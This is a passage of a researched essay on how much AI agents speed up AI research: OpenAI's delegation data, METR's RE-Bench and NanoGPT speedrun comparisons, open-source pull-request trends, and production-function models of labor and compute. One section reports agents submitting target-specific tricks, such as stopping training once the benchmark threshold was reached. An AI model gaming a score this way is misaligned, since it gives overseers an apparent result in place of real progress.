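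Much research code is not disposable, though. OpenAI's agents succeed at only 25% of tasks that involve writing code for the systems that run its models, which fits the view that AI does worse in large, mature software. They do only slightly better at building environments for training and testing models, succeeding at 29% of those tasks, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An environment is often new code, so newness alone doesn't seem to make a task easy for an agent. Environments may be hard to build because they also have to score a model's behavior correctly, and scoring mistakes are hard to see.

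AI tools may also help less with unfamiliar work than METR's results suggest. Two of Owen's participants said researchers need to know the details of an implementation to interpret its results and think of the next experiment. One of them thought writing the code yourself was part of doing good research on something new. If researchers have to study an agent's code that closely, they lose some of the time the agent saved.

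Vague goals make research harder to delegate. One interview participant gave the example of telling an agent to raise a model's score from 75% to 80% and leaving it to find out how. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes employees' work ranging from fixing a broken button, to finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what a team should build next. Most tasks in the trials were closer to fixing the button.

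Errors in research can also go unnoticed. An ordinary bug may crash a program or fail a test, but a faulty experiment can run to the end and produce a plausible number. One of Owen's participants asked what a researcher should conclude if an agent tries a new architecture and reports failure. The idea may be bad, or the agent may have made a mistake. Suppose an agent lets a researcher test twice as many ideas, but its bugs make one in five good ideas look useless. The researcher would then find 1.6 times as many good ideas as they would by writing the code themselves, assuming their own code had no such bugs.

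Human researchers also write such bugs, so better AI could turn this disadvantage into a gain. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, lists eliminating subtle bugs as a possible benefit of more advanced systems. For now, OpenAI's researchers report that AI work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

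An agent that monitors a training run overnight saves a researcher's attention but doesn't shorten the run. The labor savings are real, since Owen describes monitoring as repetitive and time-consuming, and it is one of the tasks OpenAI's agents do best. But according to a LessWrong summary of Forethought's interviews, five researchers from leading AI companies expected the time experiments take to limit progress even with a 900-fold increase in thinking.

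### Tests built from research tasks

METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research engineering. It has seven environments, each with a measurable goal such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

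An agent's advantage over people can depend on how much time it gets. In 2024, agents quickly found fairly good solutions but gained less than people from extra time, so a two-hour trial would have favored them but a research project would not have.

Models have since improved far beyond those METR tested. Clark puts the METR time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, longer than a single human attempt at RE-Bench. The original time-horizon suite included RE-Bench tasks, but the horizon also depends on many other tasks, so it doesn't measure RE-Bench performance alone.

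Even a perfect RE-Bench score would not be a multiplier on research labor. The RE-Bench paper, *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, notes that its environments are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and faster feedback. AI should do best under these conditions. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects in a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success.

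In a January 2026 note published by METR, a main author on its time-horizon paper explained that a conversion would require measuring how long people spend prompting an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand on tasks of each length. The author also warned that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can delegate. An AI that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer.

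OpenAI has also built a test from problems that had delayed its own research and engineering. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported that the company's best model at the time solved 8% of them. The problems were chosen to be unusually hard, so the figure is weak evidence of the share of everyday work that AI could do.

### Two open-source projects for running AI models

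*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* analyzes 33,228 merged pull requests from vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running large language models. Work on these programs is close to the infrastructure work of an AI laboratory, and the researchers describe the developers as early and heavy users of AI tools. The table compares each project's earliest period with January 2025 to June 2026, when agents spread.

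| Monthly average | vLLM, early | vLLM, agent period | SGLang, early | SGLang, agent period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 38 | 797 | 42 | 743 |
| People contributing | 12 | 274 | 14 | 186 |
| Merged pull requests per person | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that nearly all the growth came from more people. Output per person fell slightly at vLLM and rose by about a third at SGLang. The typical pull request stayed at around 20 added lines in two files, so individuals don't seem to have made big gains by submitting larger contributions.

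In the agent period, about 40% of each month's contributors were new to the project. Many of them probably submitted a single small change, which would lower average output per contributor and could hide a large productivity gain among regular developers. Some newcomers may have been able to contribute only because of AI. The study has no comparison group, and both projects would probably have grown quickly without AI coding tools because demand for their software was growing.

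The researchers conclude that the growth was overwhelmingly human-driven, since bot accounts submitted fewer than 0.2% of the merged pull requests. But the study could not measure how much AI-written code people submitted under their own names, so such code may still have contributed to the growth.

The evidence of a review bottleneck is somewhat better. During the agent period, the number of pull requests merged per 100 opened fell from about 69 to 54 at vLLM and from 70 to 62 at SGLang. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests in that period took more than two weeks to merge. Discussion comments per pull request had roughly quadrupled since the early periods, although bots wrote some of them. If research infrastructure inside a laboratory has the same bottleneck, faster coding will add less finished work there than in a researcher's private prototype.

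### OpenAI's record of delegated research

OpenAI has published data on tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. For each task, OpenAI estimates how long a person would have taken and whether the agent succeeded without human intervention.

The first report, from September 2026, covered January to July. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam pointed out that agents were reliable only on short tasks. They succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of the time at a task length of about 15 minutes. He saw little sign of progress, because July's results were similar to the average for the whole period.

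Later data have overtaken that reading. In its November report, OpenAI gives these success rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Progress may have been slow until July and fast afterwards. But according to The Free Press Journal, even in September OpenAI's tracking suggested that agents were succeeding more often on longer tasks than at the start of the year. Naam's conclusion therefore seems to fit short, reliable tasks better than long ones.

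OpenAI warns that the rise in the success rate could partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers have learned which tasks agents can do, the rate would rise even with the same model. But if they have responded to better models by delegating harder tasks, the rise understates how much the models have improved.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam responds to the new data by again focusing on the 80% success rate. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he puts the task length at that rate at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure. Some of that gap arises because METR timed skilled professionals who were new to each task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied,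 the gap would shrink to about threefold.

The 80% threshold may also understate the agents' usefulness. Their October results imply a success rate of about 50% on tasks of roughly two hours. If a researcher can tell within minutes whether an agent has succeeded, delegating such a task is worthwhile even if half the attempts fail. But even 80% may be far too low if errors are hard to notice. According to METR's note, some tasks are worth automating only when the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

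### Reweighting the gains for a researcher

A worked example shows how much a researcher's different mix of tasks could change the average gain. It uses OpenAI's success rates by activity, including three that TechRadar reports for August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The rest of the example is invented.

Suppose instructing an agent and checking its work takes a fifth of the time the task would take by hand, and the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. With a success rate of p, delegating takes on average 0.2 + (1 − p), or 1.2 − p, times as long as working by hand, so it saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time. Under these assumptions, the average task of four to eight hours was not worth delegating in March, but by October delegating it gave a speed multiplier of 1.18.

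The table applies the rule to three people. Each person's percentages are shares of their working time before AI, so the fixed-mix formula applies.

| Activity | Success rate | Time ratio | Software maintainer | Research engineer | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing infrastructure and other code | 43% | 0.77 | 70% | 35% | 25% |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 0.85 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
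| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 0.41 | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Analyzing results | 58% | 0.62 | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| Communication | 69% | 0.51 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Choosing what to try | no help assumed | 1.00 | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| **Speed multiplier** | | | **1.35** | **1.45** | **1.25** |

Replacing the maintainer's time shares with the research engineer's raises the multiplier from 1.35 to 1.45, mainly because agents are good at monitoring runs. The senior researcher gains less than the other two, because AI doesn't help with the choices that take up 40% of their time.

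Changing the assumed gain on each activity has a larger effect. If research code is mostly small, new and disposable, the time ratio for writing it might be 0.4 instead of 0.77, which would raise the research engineer's multiplier to 1.78. If silent errors and vague goals mean that AI saves no time on analysis and only 5% on code, the multiplier would fall to 1.20. Both arguments can be partly right if they apply to different activities. With a time ratio of 0.4 for code and no saving on analysis, the multiplier would be 1.57.

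The time spent instructing and checking agents matters about as much. If it rose from 20% to 40% of the time a task takes by hand, the research engineer's multiplier would fall from the original 1.45 to about 1.15, even if they stopped delegating the tasks on which agents no longer saved time.

The example also applies a success rate for tasks to hours of work. This overstates the gain, because agents fail more often on long tasks, which account for more of the hours. Applying the rates to all of a person's work also overstates the gain if researchers mostly delegate what agents do well. However, the example could understate the gain in another respect, because a failed attempt may leave usable code, so the researcher doesn't always have to start again.

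## People assisted by AI and AI agents working alone

Nearly all measurements of AI coding tools come from people using them. The person chooses the task, directs the tool and checks the result, so the amount of AI help depends on how many people are available to use it. Agents that complete tasks alone could keep working overnight, and a company could get more work from them by buying computing power instead of hiring. A model of AI research therefore needs separate terms for people assisted by AI and agents working alone.

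### Multiplied labor and added labor

Assistance multiplies human hours. If people work H hours in a week and AI makes each hour worth m hours of unassisted work, the laboratory's labor is mH. Autonomous work adds a second term:

$$L = mH + qN$$

N is the number of hours agents spend on their own tasks, and q is the number of unassisted human hours each agent-hour replaces, after subtracting the time people spend supervising the agent. N grows with inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models.

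Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers and AI assistance makes them 1.4 times as productive, giving it the labor of 1,400 unassisted engineers. It would have the same total if assistance had no effect and 30,000 agents, each with a q of 0.013, worked alongside the engineers. Each agent would save 48 seconds of human work an hour, and together they would replace about 400 people.

The two versions of this company look identical today but respond differently to growth. The table gives their labor in unassisted engineers.

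| | Assistance only | Autonomous agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Ten times the inference compute | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| Twice as many engineers | 2,800 | 2,400 |

The middle column assumes that the engineers already use as much AI as helps them and that the extra compute doesn't give them a better model. The last column assumes that q stays the same however many agents the company runs.

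According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. With the invented q of 0.013, they would equal 400 engineers. If the agents ran around the clock while people worked 40 hours a week, the same contribution would imply a q of 0.003.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. For 3.1 agent-hours to add 0.4 human hours, q would have to be about 0.13, ten times the value in the example. An agent-hour also isn't a fixed amount of work, because a model that runs twice as fast can finish the same tasks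 in half the time, which halves N and doubles q without adding any labor.

### Supervision limits the added term

If agents need supervision, the time people have to supervise them limits how many a company can use. Suppose each agent-hour replaces 72 seconds of human work but takes 24 seconds of an engineer's time, for the net saving of 48 seconds in the example. The 30,000 agents then do the work of 600 engineers and take up the time of 200. With 150,000 agents, all 1,000 engineers would be supervising, and the company would have the labor of 3,000. Ten times as many agents as the original 30,000 would require 2,000 supervisors, so the company couldn't reach the labor of 5,000 engineers shown in the table.

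More generally, if an agent-hour replaces g human hours and needs s hours of supervision, then q = g − s, and total labor cannot exceed:

$$L_{\max} = \frac{g}{s}\,H$$

At that limit, more compute adds no labor, and the company can grow only by hiring people or reducing supervision. Autonomous work then acts as another multiplier on human hours, equal to 3 in this example. In Demirer and colleagues' model of agents, useful output also stops growing once reviewers are fully occupied.

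### Why trials of assisted people do not estimate q

In a randomized trial of AI tools, a person works on every task whether or not AI is available. The comparison therefore estimates m, which includes the effect of any work agents did under that person's direction. Estimating q requires varying the amount of agent work while keeping human hours the same.

A q calculated from a trial is an average, but a forecast in which compute grows tenfold depends on the value of the additional agent-hours, which could be far lower. If a task takes an hour by hand, or 45 minutes of a person's attention with an agent that runs for half an hour, the agent has replaced a quarter of an hour of the person's work, which suggests a q of 0.5. But a person chose that task for the agent and helped it, and a second agent on the same task might add nothing.

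In Agarwal and colleagues' data from JetBrains, engineers' commits rose by about 10% when their token use doubled. If that association were causal and held over larger changes, ten times as many tokens would produce only 37% more commits.

A modeler who adds a qN term to a multiplier from a survey may also count the same work twice, because employees who report a fourfold gain have presumably included the work their agents finished in the background.

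A laboratory could estimate q by randomly giving some teams a much larger budget for agents, then comparing the teams' finished work. It would also have to record how long people spent supervising, because it would overestimate q if the teams with more agents worked longer.

### Why a time horizon does not give q

METR's time horizon looks more promising because METR measures it with agents working alone. According to METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, the horizon is the amount of serial human labor a model can replace with a 50% success rate. It isn't how long the model can work, and models are usually much faster than people on tasks they can solve.

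Two agents with the same horizon can therefore supply very different amounts of labor. Suppose both succeed half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, so an average attempt replaces two human hours. If one agent needs 20 minutes per attempt and the other needs eight hours, the first replaces 6 human hours for each hour it runs and the second replaces 0.25, even if spotting failures takes people no time. The value of running more agents also depends on how many suitable tasks the laboratory has left.

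The horizon is also weak evidence of how much supervision an AI needs. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, whereas most months-long projects require collaboration. The author points out that a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can handle a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or with no feedback. The value of s is very different in those two cases.

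Horizons also vary by type of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. Even on METR's own tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was imprecise, at 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

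For tasks that agents can already do, the price of inference seems to be a smaller obstacle than supervision. Redwood Research used METR's data to compare the cost of successful AI attempts with the cost of having a person do the same tasks. Limiting AI spending to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth of time horizons. The comparison leaves out the cost of checking the work, and research agents may also spend heavily on experiments.

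### Agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026) compared the two costs directly on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The contest resembles research on training large models, though at a tiny scale. Muon, a training method that a contributor invented for the contest, is now widely used.

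To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six records it could check. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

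This is probably too low. METR estimates that all contributors to the 82 records spent a total of 1,650 hours. One of the two people it interviewed said he spent about 500 hours over a year on background thinking and discussion, which METR didn't count.

METR then had six models work alone, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-tested them. The table shows the two strongest models.

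| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after re-testing | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of the speedup the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work, so the dollar figures are less reliable than the finding that the agents made small but real improvements. The horizons also include credit for changes that the maintainer would reject. Some of those changes were tricks that worked only for this exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached it.

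The runs also allow a rough estimate of q. The acceptable part of Opus 4.8's speedup was about 0.9%, or 14 hours of human work at METR's rate. If the run lasted the full five days, each agent-hour replaced about 0.12 human hours, before subtracting the time people spent re-testing and reviewing the results. But the agent had 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The human contributors mostly experimented on a single GPU, so part of the apparent agent labor was extra experiment compute.

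Ten such runs would probably not produce ten times the gain. METR explains the pattern with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents can reach only some of the possible improvements and soon run out. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting numerical settings, and the maintainer described this work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR thinks a more efficient setup would make the agents much cheaper to run but probably wouldn't raise the best speedup they reached.

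Agents have made more progress with more compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes giving Codex and Claude Code two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They ran about 10,000 experiments and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 2%. That took about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the chips alone would cost $35,000, while at METR's rate a person would need about $5,000 for a 2% gain. However, METR's rate comes from the version of the contest that counts time, and Prime Intellect used chips that would otherwise have been idle.

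METR's comparison may understate what agents can do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Agents had also contributed to the record from which the test began, so some of the improvements they find most easily had already been made. But the models' developers may have trained them on this contest, in which case the comparison would overstate how well they do on new problems.

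METR didn't measure how much people could achieve with the agents' help, so the experiment can't show whether a laboratory would gain more by having these agents work alone or by giving them to its researchers.

### Other tests of agents working alone

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

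Anthropic warns against reading the 52x speedup of the code as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The figure is also hard to convert into hours of human labor. If a person needed four to eight hours for every further fourfold speedup, reaching 52x would take 11 to 23 hours, but later speedups are usually harder to find, so the work could take much longer. The NanoGPT agents, which started from code that people had already optimized for almost two years, gained 1.5% at most.

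Anthropic has also studied a more open-ended problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If the researchers worked 80 hours in total, just matching their result would have given the agents a q of 0.1 before counting supervision, and the agents did far better. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

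Both tests gave the agents a score to improve, but many research questions don't have one. Suppose an agent does all the engineering on such a question but reaches a conclusion that an expert would reject. If the result is useless, q is zero for that project. The same agent could still save a lot of time for a researcher who supplied the judgment it lacked.

### Companies' ratings of their own automation

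Anthropic's R&D Automation Index applies Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5 to the company's research and development. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude "leads" at this level. Level 5 involves no human. Raj reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of it was at level 5.

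The company produced these figures itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined internal records such as Slack messages. Such records could overstate AI's role if people discuss their agents' work on Slack but do their own thinking elsewhere. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor metrics like these.

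Even if the ratings are accurate, 26% is not the share of labor that AI supplies. If people used to do that 26% of the work, and supervising AI takes a tenth of the time that doing the work took, the multiplier from this work is about 1.31. With no supervision, it would be 1.35. The total multiplier could be higher because AI also helps with the rest of the work, or lower if the AI-led work includes tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

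OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on supervision, both of which affect q. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that an AI classifier judged successful had needed at least one human intervention.

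METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside view, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that AI mainly assisted research and made few fully autonomous contributions. METR also saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Most of AI's contribution at Anthropic in 2026 therefore probably belongs in m.

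### Do assistance data predict autonomous work?

One view is that assistance turns into autonomy gradually. An engineer who once corrected an agent every few minutes now corrects it once an hour and may later only read its final report. In the formula, s falls while g rises, so each person can direct more work. Anthropic says that for a year its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. If this continues, a rising assistance multiplier is an early sign of growing autonomous labor, and research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility of such a speedup.

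The opposing view is that removing the last human step changes the formula. If people still do 10% of the original work and AI does the rest instantly, the multiplier is 10, and if they do 1%, it is 100. Once they do none, human hours no longer limit output, and labor grows with the number of agents the company can run. Labor could therefore jump suddenly at the end even if automation advances at a steady pace. A trend fitted to multipliers between 1 and 2 is almost useless for predicting when that will happen.

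The NanoGPT results support the second view in one respect. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 contributed nothing on their own, yet GitHub developers who adopted agents in 2025 were already producing far more code. A model can be a useful assistant even when its q on a difficult research problem is zero. The next generations of both models then made real improvements alone, and a forecaster could not have predicted when that would happen from the assistance data.

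Human judgment may be the last part of AI research to be automated. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to propose a next step from the same point. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

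Both views can be right about different work. Attempts to speed up code can be scored clearly, so agents need little supervision and may soon add labor in proportion to compute. Choosing research directions has no such score, and the gains from AI may stay tied to the number of people for longer. A modeler can allow for this by giving each kind of work its own m and q and by tracking how much human time each agent task takes. That time is a better indicator of autonomy than the overall speedup.

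METR's spending comparison is another way to detect the change. An expenditure horizon exists only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If agents became cheaper than people at every budget, there would be no horizon, and METR would instead measure agents in dollars per 1% of improvement, as it now measures people. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research under many definitions.

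## Combining the labor multiplier with compute for experiments

Researchers at an AI laboratory need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their labor doesn't necessarily double their research output. The increase depends on how the function F in the research production function combines labor L with experiment compute K. Modelers have to assume a form for F, and forms that give almost the same result for today's labor gains can give very different results for the much larger gains in forecasts.

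### Labor's share of research

The simplest common choice is the Cobb–Douglas form, which gives each input a fixed exponent:

$$F(K, L) = K^{1-a} L^{a}$$

If a is one third, doubling labor multiplies research effort by the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Quadrupling labor multiplies it by about 1.59, and doubling research effort takes eight times the labor. A modeler who ignores compute and treats a labor multiplier of 2 as a doubling of research effort overstates that effort by 59%.

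Economists usually set a equal to labor's share of spending. A company that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between staff and chips until an extra dollar on either adds the same amount of research. At that point, 1% more labor raises research effort by 1% times labor's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. That is only a rough guide to a, because training costs differ from research costs and fast-growing companies may be far from the best mix of staff and chips.

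### How compute can cap the gain

Under Cobb–Douglas, enough labor can always make up for a shortage of compute. The constant-elasticity form drops that assumption:

$$F(K, L) = \left[(1-a)K^{\rho} + aL^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the formula reduces to Cobb–Douglas. If ρ is negative, labor and compute are complements, and research effort can't rise above a ceiling no matter how much labor the laboratory adds. If ρ is positive, labor and compute are substitutes, and labor can replace compute more easily than under Cobb–Douglas.

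Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this formula to AI research with equal shares for labor and compute. The table also uses equal shares and shows how much research effort rises for a given rise in labor when compute is fixed.

| Labor multiplied by | ρ = 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
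| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

When labor doubles, research effort under ρ = −0.2 and under Cobb–Douglas differs by about 1%. No uplift study is nearly precise enough to detect that difference, and nobody measures research effort directly. With unlimited labor, ρ = −0.2 caps research effort at 32 times its starting level, while Cobb–Douglas sets no cap. We therefore can't infer from gains of today's size how strongly compute will limit later ones.

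For today's gains, labor's share matters more than ρ. Lowering the share from a half to a third reduces the effect of doubling labor from about 1.4 to about 1.25, whether ρ is 0 or −0.2. The share also has a large effect on the ceiling, which Forethought doesn't show because it assumes an equal split. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 under an equal split but 7.6 if labor's share is one third.

Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15. These come from other parts of the economy, such as manufacturing, where one well-known estimate is −0.4. Forethought gives several reasons why compute may be less of a bottleneck in AI research:

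- The economic data typically cover only about a twofold range in the ratio of labor to capital, so applying them to a thousandfold increase in labor is a huge extrapolation.
- Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, probably because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have.
- The estimates describe adding more workers, while AI could also supply smarter and faster ones.
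- Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips.

Forethought gives most weight to the argument that there are several ways to improve AI, some of which don't need compute-heavy experiments, so a laboratory can use whichever is least limited by compute. It also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because unlimited skilled labor could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize all the software involved. It therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. But its view of the ceiling is based on intuition and conversations with AI researchers, and it concedes that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

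The choice between −0.2 and 0 seems to matter sooner than Forethought suggests. Forethought argues that it makes little difference until labor has grown by several orders of magnitude, but at a thousand times the labor, the two values already give speeds of 10 and 32. A year's research would take five weeks at the first speed and under two at the second.

### Four companies, two opposite answers

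Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself from how companies respond to prices, using 27 yearly observations of the four companies in their data. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff and the two are good substitutes, a company should buy much more compute per employee. For example, if the wage doubles relative to the price of compute and compute per employee quadruples, σ is 2.

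One version of the calculation measured research compute in raw computing operations and gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. The other measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra labor adds nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

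With a labor share of one third, doubling labor would multiply research effort by 1.30 if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 2.58, and by 1.00 if σ is 0. The choice between these extremes would therefore matter even for productivity gains of today's size.

The two versions disagree because they use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Buying that much more compute as its price fell suggests that it is a good substitute for labor. The other uses the price of one full-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If companies spend a growing share on something that is becoming more expensive, they probably can't do without it, which suggests that compute and labor are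 complements.

The disagreement is about whether researchers need large experiments. If small experiments reliably predict what will work in a large model, raw compute is the better measure, and better algorithms let a lab run more experiments. If researchers have to test ideas near full size, better algorithms don't help in the same way, because the lab uses them to train more capable models and its experiments have to grow to match.

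There is some evidence both for and against the need for full-size experiments. Forethought points out that they have become much scarcer over the past decade without any apparent slowdown in algorithmic progress, which suggests that researchers can manage with smaller ones. But Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, and it changed the estimate completely.

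The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of a company's training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of full-size experiments is therefore the same for every company in every year, even though the second version is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number.

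Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true fraction had stayed constant, but both estimates could be badly off if it changed. Even the fraction in 2024 is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would mean that experiments used much more compute than training, rather than a third as much. The discrepancy may reflect different definitions of training and experiments in the two sources.

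The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. That change crosses 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar. The second estimate is always near or below 0, but once they allow for errors in the data, its margin of error extends to about 0.7, the manufacturing figure. These estimates are too uncertain for a modeler to treat σ in AI research as known.

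That gap is serious because, in Whitfill and Wu's model, whether runaway progress is possible depends on whether σ is above or below 1. Once AI can fully replace researchers, and with the supply of chips fixed, a σ above 1 means that algorithms improve explosively if φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. But if φ did exceed 1, human researchers could set off the explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

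Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Answers about doubling would help estimate labor's share, but the table shows why they would be little help in estimating the ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, a laboratory would have to ask about, or try, something like 20 times the labor.

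### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a form for F. They ask how much total research effort rises when AI models become more capable, whatever combination of labor and compute produces the rise. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up while the number of staff and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In the notation of the research production function, their condition is:

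$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} \times u \times c > 1$$

The first term, the return to research, measures how much algorithms improve in the long run for each 1% rise in research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If algorithms improve at a steady rate, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be roughly threefold a year, so the return is 1.

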